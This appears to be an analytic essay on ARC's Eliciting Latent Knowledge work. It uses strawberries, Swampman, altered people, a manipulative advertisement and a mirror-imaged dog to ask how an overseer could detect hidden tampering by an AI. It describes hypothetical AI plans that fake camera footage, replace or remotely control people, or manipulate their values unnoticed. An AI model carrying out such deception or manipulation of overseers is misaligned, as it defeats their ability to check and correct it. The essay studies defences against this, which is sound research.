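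Most of the difficulty now lies in defining "normally". Growers usually propagate strawberries from runners, which are stems that put down roots and become new plants, so a rule about seeds, taken literally, would reject nearly every supermarket strawberry. An overseer could easily add runners to the rule, and then tissue culture, in which a laboratory grows whole plants from small pieces of tissue. This is still easier than listing acceptable arrangements of atoms, because people already use these methods and know what they produce.

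The chain also has to stop in the right place. The garden strawberry began in eighteenth-century France as a cross between two American species, so anyone who traced the chain back far enough would reach plants that weren't garden strawberries. ARC's chain stops long before reaching them, at the first plant the AI hadn't affected.

### Would a perfect copy be a strawberry?

Philosophers have argued about perfect copies for decades, mostly through a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends, and moves into his house. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he has no thoughts and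 means nothing by his words.

Ruth Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, argues that Swampman isn't human either. To be a dog, an animal has to be born of dogs, not just be like them. Members of a species resemble one another because they inherit their genes from earlier members and natural selection keeps removing harmful mutations. That is why a student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog. Millikan calls a group a "real kind" if there is a good reason such inferences work for it. Some real kinds, such as gold and water, depend on what their members are made of, but species depend on history. By this standard, the assembled fruit isn't a strawberry, however exact the copy.

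On the rival view, which Millikan attributes to Hilary Putnam, a natural kind consists of things that share an inner structure from which their more obvious properties follow. If strawberries are such a kind, a perfect copy of one is a strawberry. Millikan replies that members of a species don't share the right sort of inner structure, since almost every human gene comes in more than one version.

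Many philosophers also disagree with Davidson about Swampman's mind. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists". They think a being with the same physical structure as a normal human would have thoughts about things even if it had formed at random. In an informal survey described in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Swampman was the main reason the author's colleagues gave for rejecting a leading theory that makes the content of thoughts depend on history. But someone could believe that Swampman thinks and still deny that he belongs to the human species, so these intuitions don't determine what to call the fruit. According to The Brains Blog's *Swampman*, the philosopher Bill Lycan wanted to drop the example because people's intuitions about it diverge.

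Millikan considers whether such disputes are merely verbal. William James described campers arguing over whether a man had gone around a squirrel. The man had walked around the tree it was on, but the squirrel had kept moving so that its belly always faced him. "Going around" has two senses that nearly always coincide, and earlier usage doesn't determine which to follow when they differ. Origin and structure nearly always coincide in strawberries too, but a strawberry built by an AI would have the usual structure without the usual origin.

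Millikan thinks her own dispute is more than verbal because different kinds support different inferences. One could infer from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which nobody could learn by examining other people. Knowing which inferences hold is more useful to an overseer than a verdict on the word "strawberry". Suppose the AI scanned a farm strawberry and copied it exactly. The copy should then taste like the original, affect people with allergies in the same way, and match it in respects nobody has thought to ask about. But if the AI built something just to satisfy the camera and a list of tests, the overseer has no such reason to trust its untested properties.

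Neither object came from a plant, so both fail ARC's test, and the reporter might answer "something beyond your understanding happened" about both. The overseer should therefore also ask whether the AI copied the object from a strawberry that grew on a plant, and how exact the copy is. People can understand what a copy is without understanding how the AI made it.

### How much history can settle

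ARC's chain is close to an account of species that some philosophers of biology defend. Devitt (2018), in *Historical biological essentialism*, quotes Sarah-Jane Leslie's version, on which a tiger is anything descended from a particular founding population before any further species split off. Most philosophers of biology agree that history alone determines which species an organism belongs to. Devitt argues that history and inner structure both play a part. To explain why polar bears are white, for instance, one has to say both which animals they descend from and what those ancestors were like.

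*Specious Intrinsicalism* replies that Devitt's arguments fail, but notes that, according to psychologists, most ordinary people believe in inner essences. A reporter that learned the meaning of "strawberry" from the public might therefore accept a perfect copy, while one that learned it from philosophers of biology would probably reject it. This possible disagreement supports ARC's decision not to require a correct answer.

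The strawberry case somewhat supports Devitt's view that history isn't enough. Arbital's entry lists "objects which come from strawberry farms" as a concept an AI might learn by mistake, and slugs and cardboard boxes come from strawberry farms too. ARC's chain is more specific, but it still relies on normal growth to preserve what people want from a strawberry.

Devitt also points out that a "why" question can mean two things. "Why do Indian rhinos have one horn?" may mean what makes each animal grow a single horn, or how one-horned animals came to exist. Likewise, if an overseer asks why the object on the plate is red and sweet, a reporter could truthfully answer that it contains red pigment and sugar. That would be just as true of an assembled strawberry as of one from a farm, so the overseer has to ask specifically how the object came to exist.

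### Copies whose history doesn't matter

Sometimes the history is irrelevant. Quinine, a malaria drug, comes from the bark of the cinchona tree. If an AI makes the same molecule from simple chemicals, the tablets should work just as well, and an overseer who insisted on quinine from bark would reject good medicine. Devitt gives gold as an example of a kind that depends only on structure, since anything made of atoms with atomic number 79 is gold wherever it came from.

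ARC can mostly avoid this objection, because it says only that we *may* want a strawberry that someone picked from a plant. The reporter explains how the object came about, and the overseer decides whether that history matters. With quinine, the overseer can ask about structure instead of history. The molecule has 48 atoms in a known arrangement, so "Is this quinine?" has a clear answer, though the overseer would still want to ask what else is in the tablet. A strawberry has more than 10<sup>24</sup> atoms in no fixed arrangement, so nobody can write down a similar specification for it, and a familiar history is useful partly because it makes up for the missing specification.

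The overseer in ARC's example asked for a strawberry made from scratch. No successful result could have come from a plant, so learning that this one did not grow on a plant doesn't help the overseer decide whether to accept it. The overseer has to ask about copying, or about particular properties, such as whether the fruit would poison anyone who ate it.

### When every link is slightly unusual

Devitt requires an account of a species to distinguish it from any species that descend from it. This is hard to do with ARC's chain if the AI makes small changes at each step. Suppose an AI runs a strawberry farm and changes one letter of DNA in each generation. The garden strawberry's genome has about 800 million letters, and a plant probably acquires a few new mutations each generation anyway, so a reporter could say with some justification that each plant had grown normally from its parent's seed.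 Yet even if every link in the chain looked normal, a hundred well-chosen changes over a hundred generations might be enough to make the fruit poisonous.

The overseer could instead ask why the last plant in the chain differs from the first. The full answer is that the AI chose the mutations. But Christiano and colleagues concede that ELK as they pose it can't distinguish noise in the environment from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". To an overseer who knows little genetics, the chosen mutations are just noise. Learning that something had selected the plants wouldn't be alarming in itself either, since human breeders have done that for centuries.

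ARC likens tracing the strawberry to the way it hopes to check that human reflection is working correctly. In that plan, people repeatedly choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually a slightly later version of themselves. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong. They call this a reasonable and essentially inevitable risk, because people already take it whenever they make choices that affect who they will become. The risk is easier to avoid with strawberries, because the overseer can freeze some seeds before the AI takes over the farm, grow them later, and compare the fruit.

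Stored seeds would also help if the AI had already changed everything else. If it had run every strawberry farm for thirty years, a chain back to an unaffected plant might have dozens of links. Whether each link was normal could still be a clear question, but the AI might lack the information to answer it, since tracking where a plant's distant ancestors grew would do little to help a predictor trained to forecast footage of a plate.

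If the AI had altered every plant in its first year, every chain would contain a strange link, and the method would reject every strawberry on sale. The overseer would learn that something had happened to the whole crop, but not which strawberries were safe to eat. ARC's stopping point also accounts only for the overseer's own AI. If another company's AI had altered the crop earlier, the chain would end at a plant that was already unusual, so the overseer would need seeds from before either AI had altered the crop.

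## People who look normal but have been altered

If an overseer suspects that an AI's plan has altered a strawberry, they can grow another from a seed stored before the plan began and compare the two. They have no stored copy of a person to compare in the same way, and the plan may have changed the overseer too. Cases involving people matter more to ARC than those involving chairs or fruit, because it wants overseers to use narrow questions to check that people are safe.

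Suppose an AI is responsible for looking after people, and the footage it predicts shows them eating, working and seeing their friends. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living normal lives, and functioning cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues want the overseer to be able to distinguish this history from any other that would produce the same footage.

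### From a false picture to a changed brain

They list six other histories. In each one, slightly more of the ordinary explanation is true.

| What has gone wrong | What is still true |
|---|---|
| The footage doesn't come from the camera | Perhaps nothing |
| The camera's light detectors have failed | The footage comes from the camera |
| The camera points at a moving picture of a person | The camera also works |
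| The figures are automata built to look human | The camera also shows what is really there |
| The figures are actors trained to seem happy | The figures are also human |
| Tiny computers control some of the people's neurons | They are also the original people |

As with the matching chair, everything looks normal in these histories only because someone worked to make it so. Computers that control a person's neurons could make the person behave much more strangely than usual, so if the person still acts normally, someone is using the computers to impersonate them.

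For most of the list, the overseer could also ask directly about the result. "Is there a person in the room?" has a clear answer if the room contains a robot, and so does "Is that my sister?" if it contains an actor. The last row is harder because nobody can say how many of a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons a computer would have to control before the person stopped being themselves. As with the chair, ARC asks instead why this person resembles the one who was here yesterday. The usual answer, that people don't change much in a day, is false if a computer is controlling their neurons.

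Even so, a computer in someone's brain isn't always a reason to reject a plan. Some people with Parkinson's disease have an implant that reduces tremor by sending electrical pulses into the brain. An honest reporter would say that such a patient's brain isn't controlling his hand in the usual way. But the patient chose the implant and is better off with it. As with quinine, the overseer has to decide whether the unusual history matters.

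### Why Bob said "7" and why he said "Paris"

ARC doesn't expect a reporter to mention every strange thing in a person's brain. In one of its examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in a neuron. ARC would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation. People already treat the detailed chemistry of Bob's neurons as chance because they don't understand it, and ARC treats the chemistry of the machines the same way.

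Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. This time people do have an explanation. Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. They may have no idea how a brain stores a fact, but their explanation still refers to whatever part of Bob's brain he normally uses to recall and report facts. If someone has replaced that part with a machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word, it is plainly false that Bob said "Paris" because he learned it in school.

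The two cases differ in what people believed beforehand. A reporter has to reveal a change only if it falsifies an explanation the overseer already holds. The size and strangeness of the change don't matter. If a machine replaced half of Bob's brain but affected only things the overseer attributes to chance, the reporter could leave it out.

This makes the reporter's duty depend on how much the overseer knows. People asked for a random number between 1 and 10 choose 7 more often than any other, perhaps because it seems the least obvious. An overseer who knows this might think that Bob said 7 for the usual human reason, and the machines would make that explanation false. If the overseer instead thinks such choices are pure chance, the reporter would answer only "randomness". So teaching overseers more psychology or neuroscience would let the same reporter reveal more.

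The "Paris" case is also less clear if the machine is a copy. Suppose its builders recorded the connections in Bob's brain before removing them, so that if his teacher had told him "Lyon", the machine would now make him say "Lyon". His schooling is then one of the causes of his answer, even though he no longer recalls the answer in the usual way. "He learned it in school" would be partly true but misleading, so the reporter should mention the copying. ARC's example avoids this because its machine works out the answer itself.

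ARC wouldn't even ask for a warning if tiny machines filled someone's neurons and *could* influence them but weren't doing much yet. None of the overseer's explanations of the person's behaviour would be false yet. If a later step of the plan used the machines to make Bob say "Paris", a question about that step should reveal them, but no such question would if they only ever influenced choices like his choice of 7.

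### A copy that no test can expose

In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, the commenter Ramana Kumar suggested looking for hidden changes by training an AI to propose experiments whose results would surprise the overseer. The idea was that if someone had tampered with a diamond or a person, the right experiment would give a result the overseer had confidently ruled out.

Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's report, replied with a case in which this wouldn't work. Someone swaps a human for a copy whose moral judgements differ subtly because of factors the overseer doesn't understand. The overseer wouldn't be confident that any given experiment could tell the copy from the original. Kumar wasn't convinced that such tampering exists, arguing that a belief about which world we are in must affect what we expect to experience.

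Both sides have a point. A copy with different moral judgements must judge differently sooner or later, so the difference is observable in principle. But it may appear only in hard moral cases, where nobody was confident what the original would have said. Xu also thinks Kumar's method faces a dilemma. An AI that knows far more than people do can find a surprising experiment after almost any action, including a good one, perhaps by exploiting a property of diamonds unknown to people. If developers prevent this by allowing only simple experiments, some tampering will go undetected.

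ARC's question about causes works better than an experiment in the case of the copy, because an honest reporter only has to deny that this is the person who was here yesterday and has since had an ordinary day. But suppose someone changed the original person's moral judgement in exactly the same way by talking to them over dinner. That person was here yesterday and has since had an ordinary day, so the reporter may have nothing to deny.

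### Ten seconds of advertising

ARC calls changes of this kind subtle manipulation. An everyday example is a conversation with someone clever enough to lead people into views they wouldn't really endorse. A more exotic example is a virus that has few visible effects at first but eventually changes a person's values completely. A person who checks on their predicted self 24 hours ahead can see that they have eaten and haven't been shot, but may not notice either change.

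ARC's main example is a ten-second advertisement, made with great care by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible (a stock example in AI safety of a pointless goal). Five years later, after what seems to be ordinary reflection, someone who watched it decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The person can examine every step of that reflection without finding anything wrong. If an AI judges outcomes by what people conclude after thinking things over, it will count this as a great success.

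Narrow questions don't help much here. The overseer has no detailed theory of how advertisements affect values over five years, so this one's effect counts as chance, like the cause of Bob's 7. One remedy would be to demand more from ELK, so that the AI would have to report whether anything the person would disapprove of had influenced a decision. Christiano and colleagues think the methods in their report probably couldn't do this. They instead propose an approach that doesn't require the AI to mention manipulation.

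### Comparing many possible futures

This kind of manipulation is rare unless someone is aiming for it. If one advertisement in a million would turn a viewer into a paperclip enthusiast, a viewer who sees a random advertisement is almost certainly safe. The viewer is in danger when a marketer can search through a million advertisements and pick that one.

ARC's remedy uses this rarity. The viewer could have watched any of many advertisements and had no strong preference among them beforehand, so the futures they lead to looked equally good. The AI predicts what the viewer would think in each of these futures. In almost all of them, the viewer considers a world full of paperclips a bad result, and only the viewer who saw the marketer's advertisement disagrees. The AI should therefore treat the paperclip world as one the viewer probably wouldn't like, even if nobody ever finds out how the advertisement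 worked or that it was manipulative.

The simplest way to put this into mathematics is to take an average. Let *W* be the set of futures that look equally good in advance, and let $U_w(x)$ be how good the person in future *w* would judge an outcome *x* to be. The score of the outcome is then

$$\bar{U}(x) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} U_w(x).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements. A viewer shown any of 999 of them gives the paperclip world a score of −10, and a viewer shown the other one gives it 100. The average is −9.89, so the AI shouldn't bring that world about. But if that last viewer gives it 10,000 instead, the average rises just above zero, and a single successful manipulation outweighs all the other scores. Taking the median would prevent this, since it stays at −10 however high that one score is. ARC doesn't commit to any formula. It expects many complications in making the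 idea precise, and calls it only a best guess that is plausible enough to keep working on.

The marketer may have nothing to do with the overseer's AI. In that case, if the comparison covers only the AI's own possible actions, the marketer's advertisement may appear in every future, and the conversion to paperclips won't look unusual. The AI therefore has to consider what the marketer might have done instead. It can probably do this if it is as capable as the marketer and can foresee what different advertisements would do. If the AI knows only in general terms that a manipulator is at work, ARC hopes the same general reasoning would let the AI estimate how things would have gone otherwise, and describes this as plausible but far from certain.

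Questions about what would have happened are easiest when an AI chooses by listing its options and predicting the result of each. They are much harder when they concern other agents, or future copies of the AI that make their own choices. ARC thinks this could remain an open problem even if researchers solved narrow ELK completely.

In a reply in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Christiano considered two AIs that are both trying to manipulate the same person. If one fails, the other succeeds, so changing only one AI's decision doesn't change what the person ends up wanting. The comparison would have to change both decisions at once. Christiano wasn't sure how realistic this is, but thought it didn't seem much harder than varying one decision, which is already difficult.

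The overseer's own AI may also manipulate people. ARC wants an AI to gain resources and influence that people can use later, and to judge its plans partly by how pleased future people would be with them. The AI might find it much easier to alter future people so that anything pleases them than to compete for resources. To prevent this, ARC would have people who don't live in a given future judge it with the help of the AI's honest predictions, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the inhabitants. However, these judges may not want what the inhabitants want, which ARC considers a serious complication.

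### Good arguments and bad air

A comparison that rejects rare conversions will reject some good ones. Wei Dai, another commenter on *ARC's first technical report*, asked why the comparison wouldn't filter out a good argument from a friend along with the advertisement. The reply was that it would, because the method filters out anything that significantly changes a person's values unless the person specifically wants that kind of influence.

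People can say in advance which influences they want. For example, they want food, not just any arrangement of atoms they could eat, and they can likewise choose to listen to a particular friend. But ARC's method doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating them. The reply mentions a few other things people could do, such as talking only to those they trust, reflecting separately until they are wise enough to judge one another, or committing early not to use powerful AI advisers. Dai had thought the proposal was more ambitious than this.

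ARC raises the opposite problem with its example of the atmosphere. People are adapted to breathing a certain mixture of gases at a certain pressure. Suppose that with a slightly different mixture they seem fine at first but go mad so slowly that an outside observer could never point to the moment when something went wrong. If the AI compares many possible atmospheres, people may stay sane in only a few of them. The comparison would then suggest that good reflection leads to madness.

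The table lists this beside the advertisement and adds a hypothetical case. An eighteenth-century reader raised to accept slavery might have read any of a thousand books, only one of which would have changed their mind.

| What varies | Where most of the futures lead | Where the exception leads | Which to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | Little interest in paperclips | Devotion to paperclips | The majority |
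| The book | Acceptance of slavery | Opposition to slavery | The exception |
| The atmosphere | Slow madness | Sanity | The exception |

Counting futures can't distinguish these cases. One critic of ARC's approach similarly complained that averaging over the different ways of telling people the facts assumes people are sensible on average.

ARC handles the atmosphere example with a strong presumption in favour of the future most like the conditions people are adapted to, though other considerations can overturn it. The AI could prefer to keep people in familiar conditions, or isolate them from some changes and slow down others, without knowing why the air matters. ARC doesn't give the same weight to whatever would happen by default, since the default may include the marketer.

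This seems reasonable for air, food and sleep, where we have a long record of what has suited people. It is less helpful for books and conversations, because no society has kept the same ideas for very long, and the familiar view in the eighteenth century was the wrong one. ARC considers changes to the atmosphere a general difficulty of living through rapid technological progress rather than strictly an alignment problem, since no intelligent opponent is involved. It expects that a slow and cautious approach would usually be enough.

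### Christiano's argument from understandable consequences

Christiano gave a more general reason for optimism in 2021, before ARC published its report. Suppose an AI's plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concepts for. The plan appears to leave people in control when it is described in human terms, but the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of these machines control the future. A translation that keeps only what people can understand leaves the machines out, so the answer to "Are we in control?" may be wrong.

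Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, then changed his mind, though without much confidence. His reasoning depends on four claims.

1. People don't have to evaluate everything an AI does. They have to stay safe and reflect well while the AI keeps their options open. If they do, they will eventually learn about the machines and can then judge whether they were really in control.
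2. People can describe in their own terms what it means for their reflection to go well. The machines can therefore spoil it only through effects that people can also describe in those terms.
3. An AI that causes such trouble, or is capable of preventing it, must have some understanding of these effects. If it makes detailed predictions for only a few weeks and the harm takes decades, it must be reasoning about the long term in a more abstract way.
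4. Developers can make use of this understanding without learning what the machines are. If computers made of the machines do the reasoning, the AI must either know in general why they choose as they do or simulate them, and its knowledge is available in either form.

He concludes that events people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand, provided that people can otherwise keep up with the AI. For example, Londoners who had never heard of bacteria still understood what it meant for a neighbour to die of cholera, and that was the consequence they cared about.

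The second claim needs the most explanation. Christiano imagines machines that slightly bias events in the brain that people had thought were random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Each event looks like Bob's 7 and could acceptably be explained as randomness, but over a long series the events consistently favour paperclips. People trusted their reflection partly because they thought such events were random, so learning of the bias gives them a reason to stop trusting their reflection, even if they never learn how the machines work.

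They couldn't easily find such a bias by watching the brain. If a neuron that normally fires half the time began to fire 51 per cent of the time, an observer would need about 22,500 occasions for the difference to reach three standard deviations. The machines could also change when the neuron fires without changing how often. The bias is easier to see by comparing otherwise similar futures and counting how often people end up caring about paperclips. ARC proposes the same comparison for the advertisement. Christiano's argument therefore has the same difficulties, including deciding which futures count as similar.

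### Harm that comes later

The advertisement does its harm after five years, and the harm is easy to understand, since anyone can picture a person who has given up everything else for paperclips. But the overseer has to accept or reject the plan beforehand, so the AI has to foresee the harm and report it in time for that decision.

Christiano's third claim is meant to ensure this, and it is convincing when someone intends the harm. A marketer who picks one advertisement in a million for its effect in five years must be able to predict that effect somehow, and an AI that can compete with the marketer should be able to as well. As Christiano says, it may be very difficult to get an honest account of such abstract reasoning, but not because the AI's concepts are unfamiliar.

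Other harms involve no such reasoning. Drivers burned leaded petrol for decades before researchers showed that amounts of lead too small to cause obvious illness lowered children's scores in intelligence tests, an effect nobody had intended. If an AI didn't foresee a similar side effect of its plan, it couldn't warn the overseer, even if it reported everything it knew. This limits how much Christiano's argument should reassure an overseer, though it doesn't refute him, because he is asking only whether unfamiliar concepts create an extra problem.

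Natural selection is a harder case for the third claim. The rabies virus makes dogs more likely to bite, which helps it spread, and this evolved without anyone reasoning about dogs. A process that tries many things and keeps what works can produce a precise manipulation without any understanding. An AI trained to sell things might acquire persuasive habits this way. But such a process can select only on results that have already occurred, so it would be slow to find an advertisement that takes five years to work. Manipulations that work quickly are a greater worry, though the overseer is also more likely to notice them.

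### Harm that nobody would notice

If someone replaces a person with a perfect double, friends and relatives may never suspect anything. Christiano's argument requires only that people could understand the consequence if someone told them. They would understand that the original person was dead, so this case isn't a counterexample. Xu's copy is a similar case, and the overseer would know what to ask there too.

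The argument is weaker when the harm changes the people who would have to recognise it. Suppose an advertisement reaches everyone, and in five years the whole world is content to make paperclips. People today can describe this outcome and dislike it, so the second claim holds. But the first claim relies on later people to find out what happened and object, and they might be grateful to the marketer if they found out. Christiano's argument works here only if the judgement comes from people the advertisement hasn't reached, which again requires comparing futures.

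In a harder case, the machines themselves can suffer. Their suffering need not harm anyone's health, beliefs or freedom, so it may have no consequences in human terms. Christiano would presumably reply that people who reflect well will eventually learn about the machines and can then stop the suffering. But the machines might have suffered for centuries by then. ARC grants that judging whether an alien form of life matters morally could require concepts that people don't yet have. The argument misses this harm unless such suffering counts as a consequence that people already understand.

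Finally, suppose that the machines replace Bob's neurons one at a time, each machine does exactly what its neuron did, and Bob's experience fades away while he keeps talking as before. People understand the question "Does Bob still feel anything?" and care a great deal about the answer. But philosophers disagree about whether this replacement would affect experience at all, and someone who knew what every machine was doing might still not know the answer. So a consequence can be understandable in Christiano's sense without being the subject of a narrow question. The overseer could still learn that Bob no longer says "Paris" for the usual reason, and could reject the plan without settling whether he feels anything. If the machines had replaced only neurons whose activity the overseer regards as noise, the reporter wouldn't have to mention even that.

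## A mirror-imaged dog and a mirror-imaged diamond

Philosophers already know that questions about Bob's experience are hard, but an overseer may have no warning that an everyday question is hard too. In 2022 a group of alignment researchers, responding to ARC's request for feedback on its report, discussed an imaginary robot surgeon that operates on somebody's pet dog. The surgeon's plan turns the dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works as well as before, but the dog can't live on any food on Earth, so it starves.

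The same change to the diamond in the vault would hardly matter, since the owner would still have it and could sell it. A reporter that has learned only from ordinary dogs and diamonds would somehow have to know that mirror-imaging is fatal to the dog but harmless to the diamond.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other and, like a pair of gloves, can't be turned to match. Living things mostly use only one form of each. For example, they build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. Digestive enzymes also have a handedness, and they fit only one form of a food molecule. A mirrored dog has mirrored enzymes, which can't break down ordinary meat. It could still use water, salt and the few nutrients that are their own mirror images, but it couldn't live on those.

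The trouble comes from the dog's mirrored molecules, not the position of its organs. About one person in 10,000 has a heart and other organs on the opposite side from usual, and many of these people live normal lives because their molecules have the usual handedness. An overseer who noticed that the dog's heart had changed sides and looked up the condition in humans might be wrongly reassured.

The group explains the difference by saying that mirror-imaging doesn't affect what people value in a diamond. A simpler explanation is that the carbon atoms in a diamond form a pattern that is its own mirror image, so reflecting a perfect diamond changes at most its outline. Quartz is a better example of the group's point, because its crystals come in left-handed and right-handed forms that rotate polarised light in opposite directions. Someone who keeps a quartz crystal as an ornament loses nothing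 if it becomes its mirror image, but someone who has built it into an optical instrument no longer has the part they needed. The crystal and the change are the same in both cases, so a reporter couldn't determine from a complete physical description of them whether the change matters.

### Is the dog healthy?

Someone who knows all this could still hesitate over "Is the dog healthy?", a question no vet has ever had to decide for such an animal. The dog is healthy if health means that the organs work as they should, but not if it means being able to thrive in ordinary surroundings. A normal dog stranded on a bare rock will starve too, and nobody would call it ill when it arrived. But a dog born without the enzymes to digest its food is ill. The mirrored dog has nothing wrong inside it, yet it starves even with a full bowl of ordinary food. With mirror-image meat, it might live as long as any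 other dog.

"Can it eat?" does have an answer, at least if it means "Will ordinary dog food keep it alive?" The answer is no, whether or not the cause counts as an illness, because the question is about a result that anyone could observe.

The difficulty is thinking to ask it. The group imagines an overseer who has never heard of molecular handedness and so has no particular reason to ask about food. The dog dies after an apparently perfect operation, and the autopsy finds only normal organs. The overseer could have asked whether the dog would be alive in a year, which requires no chemistry. But an owner cares about many things besides survival, and people ask whether a dog is healthy partly to avoid listing them all.

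The group would therefore like the reporter not to apply the word "healthy" to the mirrored dog. Developers could add a rule that mirror-imaging always goes too far, but the group expects that they would soon encounter another example the rule didn't cover. Moving the dog across the room and turning it around are also simple geometric changes, but they do no harm.

### A reporter retrained on its own answers

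The group used the dog example to defend a more general argument about what would follow if someone found an automatic way to identify human concepts inside a predictor. The argument uses these definitions.

- *C* is a set of cases in which the question has a yes-or-no answer.
- The easy set *E* is a part of *C* that people can answer perfectly and can recognise when they see it. For the vault, it might contain the plans that use only one actuator.
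- A reporter is conservative if it never says "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may say "no" wrongly.
- A reporter is helpful relative to *E* if it says "yes" to at least one case outside *E*.
- An automated ontology identifier takes people's answers to cases in *E*, together with a suitable predictor, and always finds a reporter that is both conservative and helpful.

A predictor is suitable if its intermediate calculations make the answer easy to extract. In the group's example, a simple function averages the activity of two particular neurons and answers "yes" if they were active. Both conditions on the reporter are necessary, because a reporter that always says "no" is conservative but useless, and one that answers at random will sometimes say "yes" outside *E* but isn't safe.

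Now suppose that someone has such an identifier. They can use it repeatedly.

1. People answer the cases in an easy set $E_0$.
2. The identifier finds a reporter that says "yes" to some case outside $E_0$. Because the reporter is conservative, this answer is correct.
3. The developers add the new case to the easy set, as if people had answered it themselves, and call the larger set $E_1$.
4. They train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, find a reporter that is helpful relative to $E_1$, and continue.

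Let *T* contain every case whose true answer is "yes". Let $B_0$ contain the ones people found in the easy set, and $B_n$ those found after *n* rounds. Then

$$B_0 \subsetneq B_1 \subsetneq B_2 \subsetneq \cdots \subseteq T .$$

If the identifier can always find another "yes" while any remain, the process can't stop until the identifier has found them all. The reporters together then answer every case in *C* correctly, even though people supplied answers only for plans with one actuator.

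The group finds this hard to believe, because people's values affect how they extend a concept to new cases. One member had recently been to a paragliding event where the distinction between licensed and unlicensed pilots mattered for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot who wasn't legally licensed arrived from another country. Classifying this pilot wasn't difficult, but there were several sensible ways to do it, and people chose between them according to their goals.

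A reporter that kept extending a concept would eventually reach cases like this, where it would have to either recognise that the concept no longer applied or extend it as people would have wanted. Both seem to require knowledge of people's values, but the reporter's training data contain only factual answers to easy questions. The group therefore suspects that no identifier can meet both conditions using such data. They looked for a formal proof but say they haven't found one. Even a proof wouldn't rule out ordinary machine learning, or the possibility of people finding their own concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece.

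### Objections to the argument

One problem is that the process might run forever without covering everything. Suppose a program can judge whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, but only if they are shorter than 100,000 characters. Each round could extend it to essays one character longer, as long as the extra characters were blank spaces at the end that the program could delete. Every round would add correct answers without bringing the program closer to judging a long essay full of words. In reply, the group suggested requiring each round to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases. If that share were a tenth, fewer than 1 per cent would remain after 44 rounds, since $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$. But this requirement is much stronger, so it would be less surprising if no method could meet it.

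Several critics objected that retraining can't create information. Someone who has already drawn every conclusion the easy cases support learns nothing by treating those conclusions as new data. The group agreed. They had never recommended retraining, and had used it only to show how much their two conditions imply. They added that the rounds of retraining might be a slow way of working out what the easy cases had implied from the start. The remaining disagreement is then about how much the easy cases imply.

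One critic argued that answers about ordinary cases don't imply enough about unusual ones. Suppose two owners agree about every ordinary dog, but one uses "healthy" to mean that the organs work and the other to mean that the animal can live on ordinary food. A reporter that has only their answers can't tell which meaning it has learned, so to be safe it has to say "no" about the mirrored dog. The group replied that this reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible. A program that seems to distinguish cats from dogs might have learned a slightly different distinction, but in practice such programs work. They work partly because they are allowed to make mistakes, though. The conservative condition allows none, even for plans unlike anything in the training data, so the reply doesn't answer the critic's argument.

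A small error rate would also ruin the process. If each new answer had one chance in 1,024 of being wrong, half a million rounds would produce about 500 mistakes, and later reporters would learn from those mistakes. The group thought that reporters trained on different sensors could check one another. This helps only if the reporters make different mistakes, and reporters that learned "healthy" from the same owner might all be wrong about the mirrored dog.

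However, the information about values might come from the predictor. A predictor trained on enough footage of people and their pets could learn that owners are distressed when their dogs starve, even if no labelled question concerned this. But the reporter would still have to find that knowledge and apply it to the question about health, which is another problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Another reply is that cases like the visiting pilot never belonged in *C*. The group defined *C* as cases with a yes-or-no answer and let developers exclude puzzles such as a diamond ground to dust inside the vault. But the group's conclusions about values depend on cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. If *C* excludes these, a reporter can be perfect on *C* without settling them, so there is no need to explain how it learned to.

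Similarly, one commenter saw no reason why every case should have a true answer. A reporter could recognise the easy cases, solve some that are hard but clear, and answer "ambiguous" to the rest. The group objected that calling a reporter conservative makes no sense unless there is a true boundary between "yes" and "no". But it would be enough for the reporter to say "yes" only when the answer is clearly yes. The process would then stop once it had covered the clear cases.

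Both replies seem right about the argument as the group stated it, but neither explains how a reporter could tell where *C* ends. Developers can keep a ground-up diamond out of the training data, but the search for plans may still produce one. The group invented the mirrored dog in reply to a commenter who thought a reporter could learn when to stop without knowing much more about human values than it could learn from the easy cases.

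### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Another commenter suggested that the reporter could notice when a case is unlike its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. If every licensed pilot in the data is experienced and every unlicensed one is a beginner, an experienced pilot without a licence is new. The group agreed that something like this is necessary. But a diamond in a new position is also new and shouldn't raise an alarm, so the reporter has to pick out the novelties that matter to people.

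*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) makes a similar point about images. A good detector should ignore a change of camera and flag a change in what the picture shows, but which changes count as anomalies depends on the task. For a program that classifies scenes, a kitchen with a bed in the middle is anomalous, even though kitchens and beds are both familiar.

The usual detectors don't separate differences that matter from those that don't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that some detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features inside the model, and others measure whether the model is uncertain which familiar label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from somewhere new. In one demonstration, a standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, at detecting dogs shown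 to an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The classifier had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats. A reporter trained on ordinary dogs would not need to represent handedness either, because it is the same in all of them.

Li and colleagues also tried keeping only the features that best separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This raised scores by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing the features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one kind worsened detection of others.

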